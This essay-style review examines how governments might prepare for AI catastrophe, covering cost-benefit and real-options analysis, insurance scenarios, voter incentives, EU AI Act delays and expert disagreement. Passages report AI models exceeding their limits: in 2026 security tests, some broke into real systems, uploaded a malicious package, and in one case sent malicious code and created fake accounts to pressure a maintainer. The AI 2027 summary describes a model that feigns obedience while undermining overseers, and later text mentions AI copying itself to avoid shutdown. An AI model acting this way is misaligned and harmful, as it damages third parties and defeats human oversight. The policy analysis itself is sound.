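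Counting only people alive today limits the problem by capping the loss. Analysts can also leave out the extreme case and check whether a measure still passes the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley do this for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their measures would cost. There is no past loss of control over AI on which to base a similar estimate, but some measures against it, such as better security for AI companies, might be worth their cost for preventing ordinary cyberattacks.

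It is harder to say how much any measure would lower the risk. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of our world and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Their best guess is five times higher. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than they give.

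A cost-benefit test is easier to apply if officials ask how large an effect a measure needs to break even. Two officials may disagree about whether $10 billion of safety research would lower the risk by 0.01 or 0.1 percentage points, but on Shulman and Thornley's values both should fund it. A break-even figure can't settle a disagreement about whether the research would lower or raise the risk. An official may expect it to raise the risk by making AI more useful and so speeding up dangerous development.

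The largest cost of a strict limit on AI may be the benefits people give up, such as new medicines AI would have helped discover. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered death rates. His 2025 estimate leaves out this trade-off because it assumes that AI development will continue. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a commentary on the 2024 paper, allows for economic growth without advanced AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. It also adds the option of pausing the deployment of advanced AI to work on safety. If a delay can make AI safer, society may not have to choose between taking the whole risk now and losing the benefits for good.

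### The value of keeping a choice open

A simple cost-benefit test compares acting now with never acting, but governments can often decide later. A *real option* is the ability, but not the obligation, to take a step in future, and keeping it can be worth money.

Suppose a new control on data centres costs an unrecoverable $10 billion. There is an even chance that the danger is real and the control prevents $24 billion of harm. Otherwise it prevents nothing. Imposing it now has an expected benefit of $12 billion and a net value of $2 billion, so it passes the test. But if research will show within a year whether the danger is real, the government can wait and impose the control only if it is. Leaving discounting aside, waiting offers an even chance of gaining $14 billion, for an expected value of $7 billion, which is $5 billion more than acting now.

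The result changes if the harm might come before the research is finished. If there is an 80% chance that a real danger strikes by then, waiting is worth only $1.4 billion, and the government should build now. Waiting also gains nothing if the research won't settle the question.

Livermore (2013) uses the same reasoning to criticise US decisions on offshore oil drilling, which officials often treat as now or never. The oil will still be there later, when they may know more about prices, extraction costs and the harm from drilling. With AI, both sides can use this argument. A company can ask the government to delay an expensive rule because money spent on compliance would be gone if the danger proved imaginary. Someone worried about misuse can ask the company to delay publishing a model's weights because it could never recall them. Other things being equal, the option to wait is worth more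 for whichever step is harder to undo.

Real options analysis can also favour spending early. Analysts add the value of any options a project creates to its ordinary net value, and subtract the value of any it destroys. Kalra and colleagues describe a study in Campeche, Mexico, which found that a high sea wall would not be worth its cost for several decades. Planting and maintaining mangroves would protect the coast in the meantime and let the city put off the wall until it needed one. Research on renewable energy may similarly lose money on its own but allow quick emissions cuts later. For AI, training government testers could be worthwhile even if they find nothing alarming for years, because a government without them could not quickly introduce compulsory tests.

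Real options analysis still requires probabilities. Anyone who rejects the even odds in the data-centre example can also reject its answer, so some planners prefer methods that do not require people to agree on the odds first.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers have more practice than most at pricing rare disasters, but they normally work from past losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that insurers cannot currently cover extreme AI catastrophes, partly because there are no past losses to work from and partly because the losses could exceed any one insurer's capital. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it filed to go public.

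The United States faced a similar problem with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. In 2002, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the largest losses with insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury has also run an annual "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers how much it would cost them. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the exercise works and argues that the government should do the same for AI.

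In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time attack a large cloud computing provider with malicious software. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash, the types of buildings affected and the time it takes to restore the cloud service, up to 168 hours. Each insurer estimates its losses from property damage, interrupted business and disability claims, and how much of those losses it and the government would each pay. An outside firm combines the answers and removes the companies' names. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, total losses came to more than $240 billion.

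The Treasury could ask insurers to estimate the cost of a scenario in which an escaped AI agent shuts down several hospital networks. This would provide a damage figure for a cost-benefit test, but not the likelihood of such an escape or how much a new law would reduce it. The insurers' estimates would also miss uninsured losses.

In an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that insurance specialists estimate the probability of each scenario as well as its cost. They accept that nobody can list every way AI might cause a disaster, let alone give each one a probability, so they would repeat the exercise to imagine and price more of the possible disasters. They would also keep the scenario writers independent of the people estimating the probabilities. The probabilities would still be judgments, but officials could compare them from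 year to year and see which assumptions had changed.

Critics might object that an AI disaster could set off others and spread worldwide, well beyond anything in the terrorism scenarios. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit reply that insurers already know how to estimate losses from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether or not AI was involved. This experience helps less with a permanent loss of human control, which is unlike anything insurers have priced. Another worry is that official disaster stories would spread alarm, but the three expect them to reduce it, because insurers would have to put figures on frightening stories and could show that some are less plausible than they sound. The terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year, so an AI version would not have to improve many decisions to repay its cost.

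## Why do governments put off preparing for disasters?

A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still never become law. Preparing for a disaster costs money now, and voters may never notice the harm it prevents. The politicians who approve a measure may leave office before the benefits arrive, or a later government may cancel it. Researchers have studied these obstacles mainly through floods, taxes and pensions, for which they have decades of records.

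### Do voters reward preparedness?

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US disaster spending with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

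The data covered almost all of the country's 3,141 counties. For each county, Healy and Malhotra added up relief, preparedness spending and disaster damage over the three years before each election, then estimated how these three totals affected the vote for the president's party. They compared each county with itself at other elections, so that places that always vote Republican or often flood would not distort the result. They also adjusted for nationwide swings.

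Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points. On average, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

Preparedness spending did reduce damage, though. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each extra dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in that cycle. Flood defences last for years, so Healy and Malhotra put the total value of each dollar at about $15, after allowing 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear. Their standard error implies a wide 95% range for the single-cycle estimate, roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the bottom of that range is more than the dollar spent. Further spending might return less than the average, since governments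 probably fund the most urgent projects first.

Short terms of office do not seem to be the main reason voters respond this way. Presidents got no credit even for projects that began and ended within one term. Voters also rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for things like clearing a town's debris. Preparedness money almost never goes to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward it if it did. Voters may also overlook preparedness because nobody can see the damage a levee prevented, but Healy and Malhotra did not test this.

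Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should put prevention first, while 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. They also looked beyond surveys, where it is easy to favour prevention, and found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

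Both findings can be true if voters want prevention but rarely hear who provided it. Television covers relief as it arrives, but few people notice a stronger levee. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think people care more about relief than preparedness. A government preparing for an AI emergency might therefore gain support by publicising the work, although an office that practises tracing escaped AI agents is harder to show to voters than a levee.

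### Who pays, and who trusts the promise?

Politicians also have to deal with the organisations that would bear the cost. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes preparedness for AI failures as a public good. It benefits society as a whole, but the costs fall on the few companies that must slow development, restrict a product or pay for standby staff. A cloud provider that builds a system for disconnecting rogue agents also protects its competitors' customers, so each provider has a reason to let the others pay. Each also has far more reason to lobby against a rule requiring such systems than any one voter has to lobby for it.

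Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

Voters also have reason to be cautious, because governments can break promises. A tax rise is certain, but the officials who promise better roads in return may later spend the money on something else. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods*, asked Americans whether they would pay a few cents more in petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was one-third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than when Congress would. Among conservatives, naming local governments instead of Congress doubled support. Their earlier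 experiment, in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), found that people give less weight to benefits that arrive later. The 2015 results suggest that some of this apparent impatience is doubt that the benefits will arrive at all.

AI policy has already gone through one such reversal. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

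### When governments accept the cost

Some governments do impose costs now for benefits decades away. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) compares how the United States and Britain prepared their state pensions for an ageing population. In 1977 Congress passed what was then the largest peacetime tax increase in US history, to build up a surplus for later pensioners. A second reform in 1983 imposed tax rises and benefit cuts worth over half a per cent of GDP a year until 1989. Britain's 1986 reform put off most of the losses by cutting the pensions of people who would retire later, and the main cuts took full effect only in 2010.

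The United States paid early towards future pension costs and Britain did not, even though Margaret Thatcher was in a stronger political position. She had a large majority and a divided opposition, while Presidents Carter and Reagan had modest poll ratings and faced a Congress where many people could block a bill. Jacobs argues that employers, unions and other organised groups look further ahead than most voters, but each would rather pass a future cost to someone else than pay to reduce it. In Britain, groups close to the government could pass the cost to future pensioners, but in the United States the groups could block one another, so paying early became the best option left.

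In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) identifies three hurdles to long-term policy: the risk of losing votes, the difficulty of predicting distant effects, and interest groups that prefer to shift costs. Distant effects are harder to predict for AI than for pensions, because most of the next few decades' pensioners are already alive and officials can count them. Even so, the 1983 US Social Security reform was meant to keep the system solvent until 2060, but official projections now have its reserves running out in the 2030s.

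If Jacobs is right, AI companies will be more willing to accept costly safety measures when they cannot leave the public to pay for an accident, which is an argument for making them liable for the damage. But the veto powers that stop a company from shifting its costs may also help it block a liability law, and Jacobs acknowledges that dispersed power can result in no change.

### Seven years of the EU AI Act

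Even after politicians agree to act, a law can take years to come into effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the proposal sorted AI uses by risk, and the Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models, including large language models. A law passed sooner would probably not have covered these models.

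In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that moved several deadlines. The dates below come partly from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (National Law Review) and SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

| Date | Step | Original date, if moved |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
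| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply, for example on social scoring | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin | |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans begin on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Added in 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Member states must have "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 |
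| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

The whole process of developing and applying the EU AI Act will take more than seven years. Between the Act's proposal and its entry into force, the length of tasks the best models could complete grew about fiftyfold, based on the doubling rate METR measured for those years. Growth has since sped up, and the main high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027.

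The EU postponed those rules partly so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for loss of control. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says the EU only gained time.

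The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warned that the AI Act might commit the EU to rules that would not suit AI as it developed, and that the Act would be difficult to amend. The amendment took less than a year from the first moves in autumn 2025, but most of it gave companies more time. A change that added costs might have taken much longer.

### Does policy need a crisis?

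Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event a *focusing event* when it draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time. The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that such events can open a "policy window", a short period in which politicians adopt proposals that specialists may have had ready for years. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) start from a similar premise in *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report on a series of crisis exercises. They think US policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises and incidents than through laws passed in advance, because the possible effects are so large and uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations likewise suggests that countries may cooperate on AI only after serious incidents.

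Hurricane Katrina shows how a disaster can create support for preparing for the next one, and how that support can fade. In January 2005, experts were already calling the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and in 2006, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, concern soon faded. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which explains some of the drop but probably not most of it. An earlier storm, Hurricane Betsy, had led to a levee programme in 1965. Its completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so Katrina struck before the work was done.

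Most disasters do not create an opportunity for policy change. Healy and Malhotra found that heavier damage in US counties did not lead to significantly more spending on preparedness.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases that the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during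 testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

A separate test in July by Britain's AI Security Institute also went wrong. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

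Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). He resigned so soon after the first disclosures that the effects of the two are hard to separate.

That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the magazine Reason, reports that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is now one of Casar's priorities for the next Congress. By early December the original bill had not become law.

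On 4 October, President Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, 2026). Four days later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, 2026). By then, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration.

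None of these steps legally obliges an AI company to do anything. The incidents and warnings changed what politicians discussed, but over these few months they did not produce the binding rules that a policy window is supposed to make possible. It may be too early to judge, since Congress took more than a year after Katrina to reorganise the federal emergency agency, FEMA. The incidents also did little visible damage, and companies could correct a faulty test set-up without a new law. A government waiting for an incident to create support for costly measures may need a much worse one. If the danger is an AI system that nobody can stop, that incident could come too late for the measures to help.

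### Preparing without a crisis

Jacobs and Matthews found that people were more willing to pay when the law put the money in a separate fund for a stated purpose. This was true for causes as different as environmental protection and border control. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure people. An AI preparedness fund, paid for by a fee on large developers, might therefore win more public support than an independent agency with a general budget, although the developers would presumably oppose the fee.

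Governments can also make preparation more visible. In the late 1990s FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in vote share for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where the programme later got some of the credit for limiting the damage.

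Another approach is to give officials a deadline. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee has to study where advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of AGI, and propose how the armed forces should adopt advanced AI and limit its risks. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. This makes senior officials consider the subject even without a crisis. But the committee deals with the military's own use of AI, so it cannot make a private company report an escaped agent.

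## What do people expect from AI, and how does their disagreement affect policy?

A government that has the money and votes to prepare still has to decide what to prepare for. People who have studied AI for years expect very different futures, and a measure that would protect the public in one could do harm in another.

### Three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement about when AGI will arrive to three *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change someone's position. The cruxes are whether present methods are enough to build AGI, how fast it would spread through the economy, and how fast AI can speed up its own development.

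Developers have improved AI largely by training bigger models on more data with more computing power. So far, each doubling of these inputs has improved performance by a predictable fraction, and some researchers see no reason why this should stop short of AGI. Others doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models have no working model of the world and cannot plan. Some go further and argue that today's models could not even invent the methods that would replace them. Developers may also run out of good human-written text, between 2026 and 2032 by one estimate, and it is unclear whether AI-written text can replace it. Both sides expect test scores to rise, so higher scores won't resolve the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can solve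 problems unlike those they trained on.

The evidence on how fast AI spreads is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the group behind *AI 2027*, reports that METR has since measured programmers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought the true figure was higher, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. National statistics are even harder to interpret, because small effects so far fit both the view that AI will always spread slowly and the view that a big change is in its early years, as electricity once was.

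*Takeoff* is the period after AI matches people at important mental tasks, when it might improve very quickly. Some researchers expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with effects the public can see at each step. Others think that once AI does most AI research, years of progress could happen inside a company in months or weeks, before outsiders notice. Still others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold AI back for a decade or more even after it can do all the research itself. The most useful evidence would be the share of AI research that AI now does, but companies keep that figure private, and a rising share might only keep progress at its present pace. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reported "early signs" that AI was accelerating its own development.

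Sarma and colleagues match combinations of answers with policies:

| View | Other assumptions | AGI expected | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough, with small improvements | Fast spread and fast takeoff | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Urgent spending on safety; preparation for rapid social change |
| Present methods need some new ideas | Gradual takeoff; speed of spread uncertain | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Steady building of capacity; close watch on key indicators |
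| AGI needs a new approach altogether | Too early to argue about takeoff | 2050s or later | Rules for today's narrower AI; funding for varied research; care not to over-prepare |
| AI will spread slowly, whatever it can do | Progress inside companies may still be fast | Varies | Labour policy that responds to effects as they appear |

Most people hold a mixture of these views. On the view in the last row, AI may improve quickly inside companies while the economy hardly changes, so governments would get no warning from employment figures.

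### Four views of what governments should do

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fast takeoff. An AI company sets its models to work on AI research, and in 2027 they progress within months from superhuman programming to superintelligence. Each generation is harder to supervise than the last. One, called Agent-4, appears obedient while it undermines its overseers and prepares to shape its successor. The scenario ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

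In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a recommendation, *AI 2040*. In this plan the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with the delay, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The group's case rests partly on its forecasting record. In mid-2026 it judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, though it had wrongly expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by then.

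Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan summarizes the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion" in his slides for the World Bank.

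Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can be harmful even if it changes the economy slowly, because a criminal can misuse a model without the reorganisation a company may need to adopt it. For misuse, they think the main issue is whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for the opposite reason: if AI is abnormal, the West cannot safely slow its own defences while its adversaries build better weapons.

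Other researchers put present harms first. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe a group that sees biased algorithms and badly treated workers as products of existing inequality, and considers out-of-control AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. This group wants companies held accountable for what they build. Corporate power is a related worry. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market and can favour their own partners when they allocate computing power. The proposed remedies date back to railway regulation: require companies to serve all customers on equal terms and make their systems work with competitors', and split them up if that fails.

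People who fear lost growth see regulation itself as a danger. *Be It Enacted*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes a federal law to override state AI rules because the states may regulate too much. People who fear China often agree, but the two groups can differ over chip sales to China, which add to American growth but may also help China catch up. Policy advice also depends on how AI spreads. Sarma and colleagues cite research by Ding, who found that in past technological revolutions, the countries that gained power were those that used a technology throughout the economy, even if another country had invented it. If the same is true of AI, training workers to use it may do more to counter China than guarding the most advanced models.

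### Measures that help in one future and harm in another

Restricting the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, might save millions of lives if the model could guide a small group through making a pandemic virus. But if the model is an ordinary tool, the restriction would prevent hospitals and schools from using it to find security flaws in their own software, and leave them dependent on a few large companies.

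Kapoor and Narayanan argue against such restrictions in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Programs that search software for security flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers use them, but defenders have gained more, partly because they have fuller access to the systems they test. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

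Controls on nuclear weapons have worked better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equally good bottleneck. With open models only months behind the leading ones, a government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of controls to say where the restrictions should stop.

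Even a few months could matter, though. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that many hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended now. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would question resilience itself. Defenders recovered from past computer worms because the worms did not keep getting smarter, but resilience may be of little use against a system that adapts faster than people can repair the damage.

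Several other proposals have opposite effects in the two futures:

| Measure | If advanced AI is a catastrophic weapon | If AI is an ordinary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence to release a powerful model | Officials can stop a dangerous release | Useful products arrive late, and officials gain power over what people may publish |
| Agree with China to slow development | Both countries gain time to make AI safe | Both give up growth and new medicines for nothing |
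| Make cloud companies serve AI start-ups on equal terms | More companies can build dangerous models, and officials have more to watch | Prices fall and no company dominates |
| Subsidise rapid adoption | Society comes to depend on systems it cannot control | Workers become more productive sooner |

Governments can also combine measures that make little sense together. Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who could understand a government that treated AI as normal and let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or one that treated it as abnormal and stopped companies from releasing dangerous products. A government that allowed the chip sales and also blocked the releases would be holding back its own companies while supplying their competitors.

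Some measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, help in both futures. For the rest, it would be useful to know which future is coming, or at least whether people could ever settle their disagreement about it.

### Can evidence or debate settle the disagreement?

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project in which people with opposed views of the danger from AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants read, debated online and by video call, and made forecasts. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events. The concerned participants were experts whom the organisers found through the effective altruism movement and through staff of the project's funder, Open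 Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
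| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Sceptics and concerned participants both expected very powerful AI this century, yet their final estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160. Agreeing on when AGI will arrive would therefore not resolve most of the dispute. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points, since sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after people arrived.

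The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theory but would respond to a demonstration, while its absence would reassure the other side. AI's near-term economic effects mattered little to the disagreement, so employment figures over the next few years may do little to change anyone's view of extinction risk.

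The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the results do not show how a less committed official would respond to the same arguments. Sceptics and concerned participants could summarise each other's arguments well, which makes simple misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for their disagreement.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied a much larger group without bringing anyone together. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026 into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for where each pair first diverged.

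On extinction, 40% of these basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. On jobs, 48% of the disagreements were about forecasts. Values mattered most in arguments about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements, because guests had different views on whether a relationship with a machine could be real.

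This seems to conflict with Bristow and colleagues, who think values do divide the two main groups of researchers. They describe one group as trying to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other as giving priority to people who are already badly off. But Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists about the same risk, while Bristow and colleagues looked at why people choose to work on different risks. Two officials could agree on every probability and still disagree about which risk should get funding.

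Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. If the finding holds more widely, research could narrow some of the dispute, since evidence helps resolve disagreements about causes and forecasts more than disagreements about values. Koçak and colleagues warn that this opportunity may not last, because people may come to treat their opinions about AI as part of their political identity.

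### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers think that warnings about extinction are themselves harmful. Legislators have limited time and funders have limited money, so attention to a speculative danger may leave less of both for addressing things that already hurt people, such as biased hiring software and fake pornography. Critics add that the warnings suit technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical future products than the faults of their current ones. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

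People who worry about extinction reply that if the danger is real, working only on present harms is futile. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* also disputes the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern, since someone alarmed by one danger from AI may become more willing to believe in another.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in writing from affecting the result. Participants then rated how capable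 AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those harms were.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still considered more likely than extinction. The main evidence that they might comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests, and the effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

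Hoes and Gilardi show that a few headlines about long-term AI risk do not make people forget present harms. But the concern that long-term risk distracts from them is mostly about institutions. A person can consider both very serious, while a committee with limited time has to choose which to address. The experiments also measured reactions soon after a single reading, so they cannot show how years of coverage might affect editors, funders or ministers.

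Institutions' actions in 2023, when warnings of extinction from AI first became prominent, are mixed evidence on whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms. President Biden's order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk concerned misuse, loss of control and similar dangers. The fourth concerned harms such as discrimination, which the organisers said other bodies were already handling. At the same time, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings.

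Talk of extinction may be a poor way to raise public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Talking about jobs instead might not get campaigners the long-term measures they want, because a law passed to protect jobs would not necessarily require anyone to report an escaped AI agent.

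### How disagreement shapes policy

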